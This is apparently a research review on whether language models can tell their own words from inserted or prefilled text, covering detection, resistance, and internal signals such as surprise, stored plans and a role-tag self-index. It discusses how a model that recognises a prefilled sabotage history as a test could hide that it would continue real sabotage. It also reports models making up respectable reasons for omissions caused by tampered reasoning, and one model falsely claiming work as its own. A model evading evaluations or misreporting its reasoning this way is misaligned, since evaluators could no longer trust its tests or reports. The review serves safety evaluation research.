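In this method, the program classifies the text by author, and the edit only makes the model output that answer. The experiment therefore shows that the model's internal states differ by author and that the difference can be learned from labelled examples, but not that the model had reached a judgment and failed to express it. The difference was also much clearer for some authors than for others. With the Qwen model, the method was right 99.5% of the time when the other texts came from people, but only 66% when they came from Llama.

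Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, compared a classifier of this kind with perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprise per token. Four open models summarised BBC articles in one or two sentences, and each article also had a human-written summary. The classifier averages the model's internal states over a text at one layer and separates the two kinds of summary with a linear boundary. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random summary by the model above a random human one, so guessing gives 50%.

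With the article in the context, both methods were almost perfect. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier scored 99.99% and the perplexity method scored 99.19%. Without the article, the classifier still scored 99.16%, but the perplexity method dropped to 47.86%. For Ministral-3-8B, the perplexity method dropped to 32.33%, which means the model usually assigned lower perplexity to the human summaries than to its own.

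Surprise is therefore much more useful when the model can see what the text was responding to, as an agent can when it looks back over its own conversation. But Ardoin and colleagues compared each model's text only with human writing, so their classifier may have learned to detect AI writing in general, which would not help a model tell its own words from another model's.

### Recalling who supplied a word

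Ranjan and colleagues tested source recall with pairs of words. In half of the pairs, the user's message contained both words and the model had to copy the second. In the other half, the message contained the first word and a blank, and the model had to think of a second word. The correct answer was "external" if the user had supplied the second word and "internal" if the model had thought of it. Because the model wrote the second word in its reply either way, it could only tell the two cases apart by checking whether the user's message contained that word or a blank.

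The study used six open models: Llama 3.3 70B, a version of Llama 4, and two sizes of Gemma 3, with each Gemma size in both a standard version and one trained to work with less precise numbers. In the first experiment, the models judged each pair either in the same reply or a few messages later. All six identified 100% of their own words. They were less consistent with the user's words. Gemma 3 12B identified only 47.9% of these when the judgment came in a later message, while Llama 3.3 70B identified all of them.

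The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that called every word its own would also get it, and most of the models did lean towards "internal". Some of the errors on the user's words also came from copying errors. When Gemma 3 12B did the whole task in one reply, it failed to reproduce the supplied word 63.2% of the time. If it then called the word in its reply its own, the scoring counted that as a mistake, although the user had not supplied that word.

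The second experiment added a delay. A model first completed a block of 10 or 20 pairs. It then saw the first words again, one at a time, and had to say where the second word of each pair had come from. It received feedback after every answer in half of the runs. Each model completed 200 runs in each of the four conditions. Overall, the models correctly identified 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the user's. Like people in similar tests, they mistook their own words for outside ones more often than they mistook outside words for their own.

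These percentages mix a model's ability to tell the sources apart with its readiness to answer "internal". Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. A hit is a word of the model's own that it calls its own, and a false alarm is a word of the user's that it calls its own. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is zero. The measure of ability, d', is the difference between the two positions:

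d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Without feedback, the models called 38.5% of their own words and 23.7% of the user's words their own:

d' = z(0.385) − z(0.237) ≈ −0.292 + 0.716 ≈ 0.42

A d' of zero means a model cannot tell the sources apart. A d' of 0.42 corresponds to about 58% correct answers from a model with no bias toward either answer.

This calculation pools models and runs that favor different answers, which can distort d'. Ranjan and colleagues therefore calculated d' separately for each run and then averaged the results. Without feedback, most models were near zero. One of the larger Gemma models called every one of its own words external in 376 of 400 runs. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with an average of 2.01 on the short list and 1.62 on the long one. It did well on the short list, where a run without mistakes scores only about 2.8 because the study tested just five words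 from each source and applied a correction to perfect scores.

Feedback raised the models' score on their own words from 38.5% to 56.7%, but lowered their score on the user's words from 76.3% to 56.5%. On these pooled figures, d' fell slightly, from 0.42 to about 0.33. On average, the models became more likely to call a word their own, but no better at telling which words were. Individual models changed in opposite directions. On the short list, d' rose from 2.01 to 2.28 for Llama 3.3 70B but fell to −0.95 for Gemma 3 12B, which means Gemma claimed the user's words as its own more often than it claimed its own words. Feedback also made the models fail more often at copying the user's words.

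The models rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 6. On average, correct answers were rated 0.06 points higher than wrong ones without feedback and 0.06 points lower with it, so confidence was of almost no use for spotting mistakes. When Llama 3.3 70B received feedback on the short list, a random correct answer had only a 34% chance of a higher rating than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. This low figure partly reflects different levels of confidence about the two sources, since feedback improved the match between confidence and accuracy on the user's words.

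### How far the recall result reaches

A model can look up the answer only if the software has kept the earlier messages. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models in Ollama, a program for running open models locally, with the default context length, which was 2,048 tokens according to an older version of Ollama's *FAQ*. Ollama's *Context length* now lists defaults of about 4,000, 32,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the graphics card's memory. According to a comment in Ollama's source code, if a conversation is too long, the program cuts messages but always keeps the system messages and the latest one. A model could then receive a question about a pair no longer in its context and would have to guess.

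Missing messages probably don't explain the whole result. By a rough count, a pair and its reply take about 50 tokens, so the short list without feedback should fit into 4,000 tokens, yet most models still scored near zero on it. Missing messages should also have lowered accuracy more on the longer list, but without feedback, doubling the length hardly changed accuracy. They are harder to rule out in the runs with feedback, because feedback added perhaps a hundred tokens to each message and the longer list did lower accuracy.

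If the context was complete, the failures are strange, because the models only had to find a pair among at most 20 and check whether it had a blank. Feedback should have made this even easier, since it included each pair's type. The wording and format may have confused some models. The question was about the word "you reported" as the second word, which describes copied words as well as invented ones, and the messages were in JSON, a format for structured data.

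The six models, all from 2024 or 2025, performed very differently. Llama 3.3 70B did much better than Llama 4, which has more total parameters but uses only some of them for each token. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the number of parameters in use matters more than the total, but six models are too few to establish this.

Tests on stronger models seem to cover recognition rather than recall. The closest to a recall test is another version of the test by St. Amand and colleagues, which placed texts in earlier assistant turns and then asked the model who wrote them. When choosing between two such turns, against a model of equal strength, Claude Opus 4.1 would be right an estimated 79% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 69%. With a single turn, all twelve models in the analysis were within five percentage points of chance, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the best at 54%. Nothing in those conversations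 recorded who had written the turns, so the scores don't measure how well these models would do if they could look up the answer.

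## Do models notice when their earlier turns have been replaced?

Safety researchers can test whether an agent would continue stealing data by giving it a history in which it has already started. The result is hard to interpret if the model can detect that the history isn't its own. Wang and colleagues measured how often models can do this.

Wang and colleagues used low-stakes questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbuster games, because a model may object to a plan for world domination regardless of who wrote it. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, and about half remained after the researchers removed duplicates. They put each question to a model in seven wordings and kept it only if the model chose the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 chose consistently on 652 questions. Eight models accepted prefill and had enough stable preferences to be included.

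The researchers then inserted text arguing for one of the two options. In some cases, the text was reasoning or the start of an answer, cut off mid-sentence for the model to continue. In others, it was a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for "one final answer". In the main experiment, the tested model had written the inserted text itself in a separate conversation, where it was told to argue for a given option.

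Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance. Detection is how often the model answers "not me" when asked afterwards whether all of its earlier words were its own. The model had to answer without reasoning first. Resistance is how often the model's final position differs from the one in the inserted text, usually because the model returns to the option it normally picks.

When the text argued against its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of insertions in the reasoning, 35% at the start of the answer and 9% in an earlier turn. It never answered "not me" about an untouched conversation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on altered and untouched conversations, so for insertions at the start of the answer it is

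(0.35 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.675

or about 68%, where guessing gives 50%. The model missed about two insertions in three but raised no false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected far more, 89% in the reasoning and 66% at the start of the answer, with false alarms in at most 4% of untouched conversations. Four of the eight models, among them Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, detected almost nothing.

Detection depends heavily on how the question is worded. Under the most effective prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the replaced reasoning. When it was asked whether it had written every word, with no mention of tampering, its accuracy fell for all three kinds of insertion. A warning at the start of the conversation raised its detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and its resistance by 17 to 45. But the warning also raised the share of answers scored as resistance from 1% to 12% in untouched conversations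 with an earlier turn, where there was nothing to resist.

### Why noticing and resisting come apart

Opus 4.5 resisted replaced reasoning 48.6% of the time, more often than it detected it. One might expect the model to resist because it has noticed, but across all models and conditions the correlation between the two measures was only 0.08. For Opus 4.5, between 32% and 40% of trials showed one without the other:

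| Where the text was inserted | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

In the three Claude models tested, detection and resistance depend on different cues. Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted texts without changing the argument, and compared texts for and against the model's usual preference. They report the effects as odds ratios, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). For Opus 4.5, rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 and had little or no effect on resistance. Arguing against the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 32 but the odds of detection by only 1.7. The other two Claude models showed the same pattern. In Gemini 3 Flash, however, detection depended on the position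 argued and not at all on the wording.

The figure of 32 is partly a result of how resistance is defined. If the inserted text already argues for the model's favourite, the model can "resist" only by abandoning a choice it made seven times out of seven. A separate experiment gives cleaner evidence. It brought back questions on which Opus 4.5 had been less consistent, and resistance rose steeply with consistency while detection stayed flat. A firm preference therefore pulls the model back to its usual choice whether or not it detects the replacement.

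Models detected inserted text less often when it imitated their own style. When the writer of the inserted text first saw five of the target model's ordinary answers, Opus 4.5's three detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, 35% to 0% and 9% to 0%. Sonnet 4.5's detection of replaced reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance also fell, but by less. Lookalikes mislead human memory in much the same way. Making the style stranger sometimes had the opposite effect. Gemma 3 27B answered "not me" to 96% of texts rewritten in "uwu", a babyish internet dialect, but to only 1% of texts rewritten in capital letters.

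Opus 4.5's own explanations also point to style. For insertions at the start of the answer, 77% of the explanations mentioned a voice that didn't sound like the model's. For replaced reasoning, 97% mentioned an odd structure, almost always a visible "thinking" tag. The tag was there because outsiders can't write into the hidden reasoning of closed models, so the researchers had put the reasoning in the visible answer. That makes the 95% figure hard to apply to real hidden reasoning. But the untouched examples that Wang and colleagues print for this condition also contain the tag, so it may not be how the model told replaced reasoning from its own, even though its explanations cited it.

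In half of the explanations for earlier turns, the model cited a contradiction between the earlier answer and the final one. The model answers the detection question last, so if it has just gone back to its usual choice, it has created that contradiction itself. It can therefore resist a replaced answer before detecting the replacement, and then use the contradiction as evidence that the answer was replaced.

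Resistance and detection diverged even more on questions about morality and AI safety. Opus 4.5's resistance to replaced reasoning rose from about 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%. Almost none of its continuations blamed the replaced reasoning on an outsider. In one, after an inserted turn had condemned waking a niece for school, the model reversed the verdict but attributed the inserted one to its own "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

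### Transcripts of agents at work

Preference questions are short and artificial, so Wang and colleagues also tested longer histories. They took 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as copying out model weights or sabotaging research. They cut each transcript off at a late point, let the tested model take the next step, and then asked it who had produced the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

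That number has no control, because nobody had transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had really done such things. We therefore can't tell how often it would also disown bad behavior that was its own.

Harmless transcripts allow the comparison, because each model can produce some of its own. The researchers used software repairs from a benchmark called SWE-bench, simulated agent tasks and everyday chats. With the basic wording of the question, Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 80% on the repairs and 52% on the chats, while GPT-5.2 reached 41% and 74%. Changing the wording could lower a high score or raise a low one. Opus 4.5 fell to 52% on the repairs when told to think carefully first, whereas Opus 4.6 rose from 54% to 86% when given a description of how prefill works and what to look for. If the models were recognising their own work, their scores should not vary this much.

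Part of the variation comes from cues that have little to do with authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a repair as their own if it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6 made the opposite error and denied authorship of nearly everything, including most of its own successful repairs.

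Inspect, the researchers' testing program, accidentally introduced another cue. It stored an identifier with each GPT-5.2 message and, on reloading, sometimes wrote the identifier into the text as an encoded tag that the tested model could read but Inspect's viewer did not show. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as grounds for answering "not me". Without them, its measured attribution rate fell from 34% to 10% on chats, rose from 43% to 51% on software repairs, and hardly changed on agent tasks, so the tags inflated only some of the scores.

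For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 conversations from public datasets, with one assistant turn either left alone or replaced, usually with another model's text. The tested models had not written the original turns either, so this tests whether they can spot a turn that doesn't match the others, not whether they recognise their own words. Each model rated how likely it was that someone had inserted the turn. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen replaced turn gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen original, so guessing gives 0.5.

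Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.71 and the older Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.52. GPT-5.2 scored 0.66, but three older GPT models scored below 0.5, which means they rated the replacements less suspicious than the originals. Perhaps the replacements read more like a modern assistant's writing. In one conversation about crime in Richmond, Virginia, the original turns were brief and chatty, and the inserted one was a tidy list of resources. GPT-4o-mini, which had written that list, gave it a 10% chance of being an insertion, and Sonnet 4 gave it 85%.

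Models rarely mentioned tampering unless asked about it. When the researchers told them only to continue the conversation, each of the 14 models mentioned it in fewer than 1% of its replies, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. In one test item, a passage about a software tool called LangChain interrupts a conversation about a Holocaust denier. Sonnet 4 reported 100% confidence that someone had inserted the passage when asked directly, but when told to continue, it returned to the subject of the denier without mentioning the interruption.

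### Edits to a model's reasoning

Preferences have no right answer, and a model might be better at noticing a change in a chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning that leads to a solution. Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues ran the first, informal test of this in *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering* (2025), giving mathematics problems to DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The models seldom flagged edits, though they did so more often when an edit contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

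Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, extended that work to four open models and to questions from science, the humanities and a mathematics competition. They altered half of the chains and warned the models that they might have done so. The models mostly detected changes slightly better than chance, and often not significantly so. On two of the three question sets, most results stayed at that level even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning. Without the warning, the models performed at chance.

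The models did about equally well when the edited chain of reasoning came from a different model. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models' limited ability to detect edits comes from spotting abnormal reasoning in general, not from familiarity with their own. Their test of whether models could locate an edit supports this. When told that someone had inserted one irrelevant step, the models identified it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on one set of questions. They found a paraphrased or missing step only a few percent of the time.

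These results look much worse than Sonnet 4.5's 89%, but the tests used different kinds of edits as well as different models. A paraphrased step in a physics problem still leads to the same answer, whereas Wang and colleagues' insertions argued for something the model didn't want. Closed models might also do better, but Napa and colleagues could not test them because outsiders can't edit the reasoning through those models' interfaces.

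Doubt may explain how a model can recover from an edit it hasn't detected, since it can doubt a step that looks wrong regardless of who wrote it. According to *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), several kinds of disturbance made models express doubt, which helped them recover, though irrelevant or hostile insertions could more than triple the length of the reasoning. Paraphrasing the reasoning suppressed doubt and lowered accuracy.

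Models can also follow inserted reasoning that is plainly bizarre. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a line of reasoning that ruled out Einstein because he was human and the writer hated humans. Across 50 such questions, the expected name appeared in more than 99% of ordinary lists. After the insertion, it appeared in 26% of DeepSeek-R1's lists and 8% of the lists from each of two Qwen models. Models attributed the omission to the user's request when a similar line was in the user's message, but put it in the first person ("I should avoid Lincoln") when the line was in their reasoning.

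When asked why they had left the name out, the models gave the inserted reason in 1% to 18% of cases and usually made up a respectable one instead. Hao and colleagues call this concealment, but they counted a reply as disclosure only if the model presented the inserted reason as its own. A reply saying that someone had tampered with the reasoning would have counted as non-disclosure, so the experiment can't show how often the models noticed the tampering.

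### Tests that rely on prefilled text

If a model stops when a developer gives it a prefilled history of sabotage, it may be rejecting sabotage, or it may have recognised that it didn't write the history and suspected a test. In the second case, it might still continue sabotage that it had begun itself, and the developer would think it safer than it is. Existing results don't show that this happens. On the high-stakes questions, Opus 4.5 resisted most while detecting little, which fits disapproval better than recognition. But a low detection rate doesn't rule out recognition, because asking a different question can raise the rate from a third to 95%. A model's failure to mention an inserted turn is even weaker evidence, since models that can spot one almost never mention it.

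Wang and colleagues recommend that testers measure prefill awareness and report detection and resistance separately. Their results also suggest some simple precautions. Testers can base the inserted text on samples of the target's own writing, check the raw requests for stray tags, and include unaltered transcripts to measure how often the target wrongly disowns its own turns. They would have to repeat the measurement for each new model, because newer models in the Claude family were mostly better at spotting replaced turns.

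Results also depend on where the text is inserted. Newer Claude models don't accept a prefilled final turn, so outside testers can only insert whole earlier turns. Those were the hardest insertions for Opus 4.5 to detect, but they also give the model a new turn in which it can change its position. In 28% of trials, it did so without detecting the insertion.

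## What inside the network marks text as the model's own?

The simplest signal a model could use to notice a replaced turn is how well the words fit its predictions, but probability theory limits how much the model can learn from this.

Suppose only two writers could have produced a passage, the model and one other. The log-likelihood ratio compares how probable each token x_t was for each writer, given the tokens before it, and adds up the differences:

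L = Σ [ln P_model(x_t) − ln P_other(x_t)]

A positive L is evidence that the model wrote the text, and a negative L is evidence that the other writer did. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) uses the same ratio to distinguish AI text from human text and explains that it keeps all the information needed to judge authorship as accurately as possible.

In an invented example, the model writes 20 tokens with an average surprise of 0.9 nats per token under its own predictions and 1.2 under the other writer's. The difference is 0.3 nats per token, so the total, L, is 6, and the passage is about 400 (e⁶) times as probable from the model as from the other writer. Five tokens would give an L of only 1.5. If the other writer imitated the model so well that the difference shrank to 0.02 nats per token, 20 tokens would give an L of 0.4, and it would take 300 tokens to reach 6.

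Real passages scatter around these averages. If L roughly follows a normal curve, its variance is twice its average, which gives the share of the model's own passages that would wrongly point to the other writer:

| Invented case | Average L | Odds that the model wrote it | Own passages that point the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens, ordinary writer | 1.5 | 4.5 to 1 | 19% |
| 20 tokens, ordinary writer | 6 | 400 to 1 | 4% |
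| 20 tokens, close imitator | 0.4 | 1.5 to 1 | 33% |

These odds hold only if both writers were equally likely to begin with. In an agent's context, most of the text may come from tools. If the model wrote only one passage in ten, the odds that it wrote the five-token passage drop to about 1 to 2, so the passage more likely came from another source.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that enough independent samples will distinguish any two writers who differ at all. Schnell adds that a longer text never makes the best possible judge worse, but the judge's errors may not shrink to zero without further assumptions about how the writers differ. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) also found that larger GPT-2 models were better imitators, producing output statistically closer to human web text.

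A network can't calculate L exactly, because it has its own predictions but not the other writer's. But it can register whether a text is more surprising than its own predictions implied.

### Certainty after its own words

G. and Lindsey looked for a marker of the model's own text in next-token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. They report that for models trained as assistants, entropy is three to four times lower on the model's own text than on other text. The gap can be even larger, as with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. But chat replies and web pages differ in many ways besides their author.

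A fairer comparison used five models from different companies. Each answered the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?", and then read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If the cause were one model writing more predictable prose, all five should have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. The pattern also held when G. and Lindsey told all five to write in the same style, either as pirates or as scientists.

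The role tag had a separate effect. Llama's entropy was lower when the text was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's turn or had no tags, but its own answers had the lowest entropy in all three cases. Its base model's entropy was not especially low on the same texts.

The advantage for a model's own text also grew with model size. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. G. and Lindsey tested only two or three models of each size.

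To see when the effect appears, they measured it in successive published versions of OLMo-3 32B, an open model. The base version showed no advantage when it read its own text. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, the advantage appeared only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers extended it to text in the user's turn and text without tags. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then widened the advantage.

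The first two of these stages do not require a model to train on text it has just generated, so it is surprising that they were enough. G. and Lindsey suggest a feedback effect in which training on assistant turns makes a model more certain in those turns, its words then match its predictions more closely, and the closer match makes it more certain still.

They tested the link between surprise and certainty by holding a context fixed and changing only the next token. Let H be the entropy before that token, S the token's surprise and ΔH the change in entropy after the model reads it. The results roughly fit a straight line:

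ΔH/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

The fraction (S − H)/H measures how much more surprising the token was than expected, relative to the model's uncertainty H. If H is 1 nat and S is 3 nats, the fraction is 2. The coefficient a measures how strongly entropy responds to that excess. It was positive and similar in chat and on web pages, for both the base model and the assistant. The term β is the relative change in entropy when a token is exactly as surprising as expected. It was close to zero on web pages and strongly negative in chat, so at the start of an assistant's reply the model becomes more certain even after such a token.

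Surprise also seems to be a cause of the change. G. and Lindsey averaged the network's internal states after tokens of similar surprise, then pushed its states towards one of these averages, a technique called steering. Steering towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards low surprise lowered it. The network also represents entropy, but steering along that representation barely changed the output.

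None of this requires the network to classify text by author, because a model's own words may simply lead to places where it finds the next word easy to predict. But one control suggests a more specific difference. When G. and Lindsey kept the model and chat format the same and replaced only the assistant's turns with another model's, the directions in which the network represented surprise and entropy changed almost completely. However, the replacement text came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, so a difference in style or quality could also explain the change.

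### Comparing an answer with a plan

An assistant model tends to settle on a topic before writing its first word, which could give it a plan to compare with the answer. G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each of eight requests, such as "Think of a food", and the assistant's choices were much more concentrated than the base model's for every request. When they placed "Haggis is" at the start of the answer, the assistant's later predictions had higher entropy after "Think of a food" than after "Describe haggis". This held for all eight topics, but the pattern reversed in the base model, perhaps because the opening words narrowed down a request that had left the topic open.

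The model could also report such prefills. G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there was a 50% chance that someone had written the beginning of its response, and asked it to answer, analyse its answer and give a verdict on whether this had happened. To find out what the verdict depended on, they edited the model's cache, which stores numbers called keys and values for every token at every layer. Attention uses these numbers to process later tokens, so overwriting the entries for the user's message changes what information about it is available at later positions, without changing the visible text.

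In one direction, the model answered "Think of a food" freely, for example with "pizza". G. and Lindsey then replaced the entries for the user's message with those from "Describe haggis". The model then reported that its answer had been prefilled, although it had not. This worked for each of the eight topics at one or more points of intervention, and for five of them when the replacement began at the first word of the answer.

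In the other direction, the answer to "Think of a food" began with a real prefill, "Haggis is", which the model normally reported as prefilled. The same replacement made the stored information agree with the prefill. The probability of the verdict "prefilled" then fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 for the five topics tested to below 0.01 for four of them and 0.16 for the fifth.

The replacement worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began its analysis. The model therefore seems to make the comparison when it has to judge who wrote the text, rather than tracking authorship as it reads.

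G. and Lindsey interpret the stored information as the model's intention. But entries computed from "Describe haggis" also contain the request itself. A model that only checked whether the answer suited the question would behave the same way, because pizza is a strange reply to a request about haggis. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on information stored at the user's message, but not how much of that information is a plan.

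The result separates the verdict from the surprise signal. G. and Lindsey split the effect of the replacement into a part along the network's representations of surprise and entropy, and a remainder. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder reproduced the whole effect. This may explain why a model can be measurably more certain after its own words yet fail to say who wrote them when asked.

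### Making an odd word seem intended

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey changed something closer to only the model's intention. The user showed Claude a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", in Claude's answer, and the user then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident.

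Lindsey then added a pattern of activity representing the concept of bread to the model's internal states while it read the sentence, before the odd word appeared. To find this pattern, Lindsey compared the model's states just before it answered "Tell me about bread" with its states just before it answered similar requests about other words. With the pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason for it.

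Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and three controls narrow the explanation:

- Planting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, so disturbing the network was not enough.
- Planting the matching concept after the odd word, while the model read the question about it, did not reproduce the effect either.
- A separate test found that models could still copy out the sentence correctly while a concept was planted in it, so the planted concept need not overwrite what the model reads.

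The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed it most clearly, and many other Claude models showed it less strongly. Lindsey suggests that attention compares the word in the answer with the word the model had been about to produce. In this account, the model uses its earlier predictions instead of working out from the text alone what it would have produced.

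The planted pattern might still make bread seem relevant to the sentence without giving the model a plan to say it. Lindsey acknowledges that the model could be using anything from the raw text to a fully formed intention. When the inserted text is harmful, models can rely on other cues instead. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, found that open models disown such text largely through the same mechanisms that make them refuse harmful requests.

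### Is this introspection?

Most of the dispute concerns a related experiment, in which Lindsey planted a concept and asked the model whether it noticed an "injected thought". At the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Opus 4.1 never reported an injected thought when Lindsey had planted nothing.

Critics argue that planting a concept may simply disturb the model's yes-or-no answers. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found that a general shift towards "yes" fully explained the apparent detections in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *Introspection or Entropy* extended the test to 14 open models. On average, planting a concept moved answers to questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" at least as far towards "yes" as answers to "Do you detect an injected thought?". It made confident "yes" and "no" answers less certain, including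 correct "yes" answers.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two larger models, Llama 3.1 405B and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. When they planted concepts at certain layers, the models reported detecting them more often than their bias towards answering "yes" to control questions would explain. But the models often couldn't identify the concept, and about three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess at its content.

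Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, planted a concept in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed an earlier turn, then removed it before asking about it. This avoided the common objection that the concept could directly influence the answer. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such a change, planting a concept raised the probability of "yes" from about 0.8% to 39.9%. Without the document, it rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The network's later layers also carried information about which of nine concepts had been planted. However, answers to some confusing factual questions also shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, and the same document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate.

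A general pull towards uncertainty is a poor explanation for the "bread" result, because an unrelated concept should then have made Claude doubt its first answer just as much. *Introspection or Entropy* accepts that models use earlier internal states to judge whether a prefill was theirs, but argues that this shouldn't be called introspection, because a report can depend on an internal state without the model representing that state as its own.

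Source attribution doesn't depend on settling that argument, because a model could use its earlier predictions to recognise inserted text whether or not the process deserves the name. But the rates matter, because a check that works a fifth of the time under the best conditions would be a weak defence. Training might improve it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which brief fine-tuning enabled models to detect planted concepts with up to 95.5% accuracy.

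### A direction for "self"

A model's answer to "Did you write this?" can also depend on how typical the text is of an assistant. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) studied one small model in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. When shown one text at a time, the model distinguished its own texts from human ones better than chance on three of four datasets, with accuracies of 57% to 66%. The base model performed at chance.

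The researchers took 290 pairs of texts that the model had attributed correctly and subtracted its average internal state for the human texts from its average for its own, which gave a direction in the space of internal states. Adding this direction in the middle layers made the model claim essentially any text as its own, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any text. With the direction added, the model responded to a newspaper passage about election lawsuits with "I think that I wrote this!" When the researchers removed the direction, the model's claims of authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%, regardless of who had written the text.

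Ackerman and Panickssery also added the direction only to the tokens of the text under judgment, a method they call "colouring", because steering an answer doesn't show that the model reads texts differently. Colouring changed whether the model labelled a single text as its own, and which of two texts it picked as its own.

Cheerful, conversational texts activated the direction most strongly, while unpleasant or very technical texts activated it least. The direction therefore seems to track the assistant's style more than authorship. When Ackerman and Panickssery made all texts the same length, the model could still distinguish its own writing from human writing, but barely from that of other AI models. An imitator can also copy style, which is consistent with the sharp fall in Claude Opus 4.5's detection of inserted text when that text resembled its own.

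The direction was also active in the base model, but it was unrelated to the answers there. The later training seems to have taught the model to use information it already had. Surprise played little part in the model's judgments, since their correlation with perplexity never exceeded 0.16. The separate routes that G. and Lindsey found could explain this, though they found them in a much larger Llama model.

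### A mark that follows the role tag

The mark that most directly affects behaviour may not depend on the writing. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed identical text in assistant, user and system messages and compared the network's internal states. In 13 of 25 open models, the states for the assistant version differed from those for the other two, which resembled each other. Li and colleagues call this difference a self-index.

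When asked who had written the message, seven of the 13 models with the self-index reliably identified the assistant version as their own. None of the 12 models without the self-index did, even though the role tag shows who wrote it. The main test was slightly unnatural because the assistant's message opened the conversation, but the pattern held when the message answered a user's request.

To test whether models use the mark, Li and colleagues edited eight directions per layer in six models. When they gave an assistant message the values of a user message along those directions, the rate at which the models claimed the message as their own fell to 7% or less. The reverse edit made every model claim user messages more often, though the size of the effect varied widely. The models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers correctly.

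The edits also affected behaviour when nobody asked about authorship. In a number-guessing game, the writer of one message claimed to have chosen the secret number. The model was supposed to wait for a guess if that message was in the assistant's turn, and to guess if it was in the user's turn. In the models that could play the game, editing the mark changed which role they took, always in the predicted direction.

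The researchers had written all the messages, so the self-index follows the label rather than the author and would mark a prefill as the model's own. It can also depend on formatting. The template for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to earlier assistant messages. When Li and colleagues left the block out and the model answered without reasoning, its probability of claiming such a message fell from 0.79 to 0.10. When it reasoned first, it still claimed 63% of the messages that lacked the block.

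### How close these signals come to an efference copy

None of these signals can be used to distinguish the model's own words from a perfect imitation, as an efference copy could. The self-index comes closest to a tag because it can differ between two identical texts, but it depends on how the harness labels each text. Li and colleagues compare it to a corollary discharge, which fits its effect on later processing better than its origin.

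The surprise signal does not distinguish the model's own text from predictable text written by someone else. It also works differently from the usual signal in animals. When text closely matches the model's prediction, the model becomes more certain of what comes next, whereas an animal's brain typically responds less to a sound it predicted.

A stored plan is a better candidate in one respect, because it exists before the words and helps produce them. The model could use it to detect a fluent prefill on the wrong topic, even if the style were perfect. But the plan exists whether or not the model goes on to write the answer. If someone inserts the answer the model was about to give, the plan and the text agree, as they did when G. and Lindsey replaced the cache entries to match "Haggis is".

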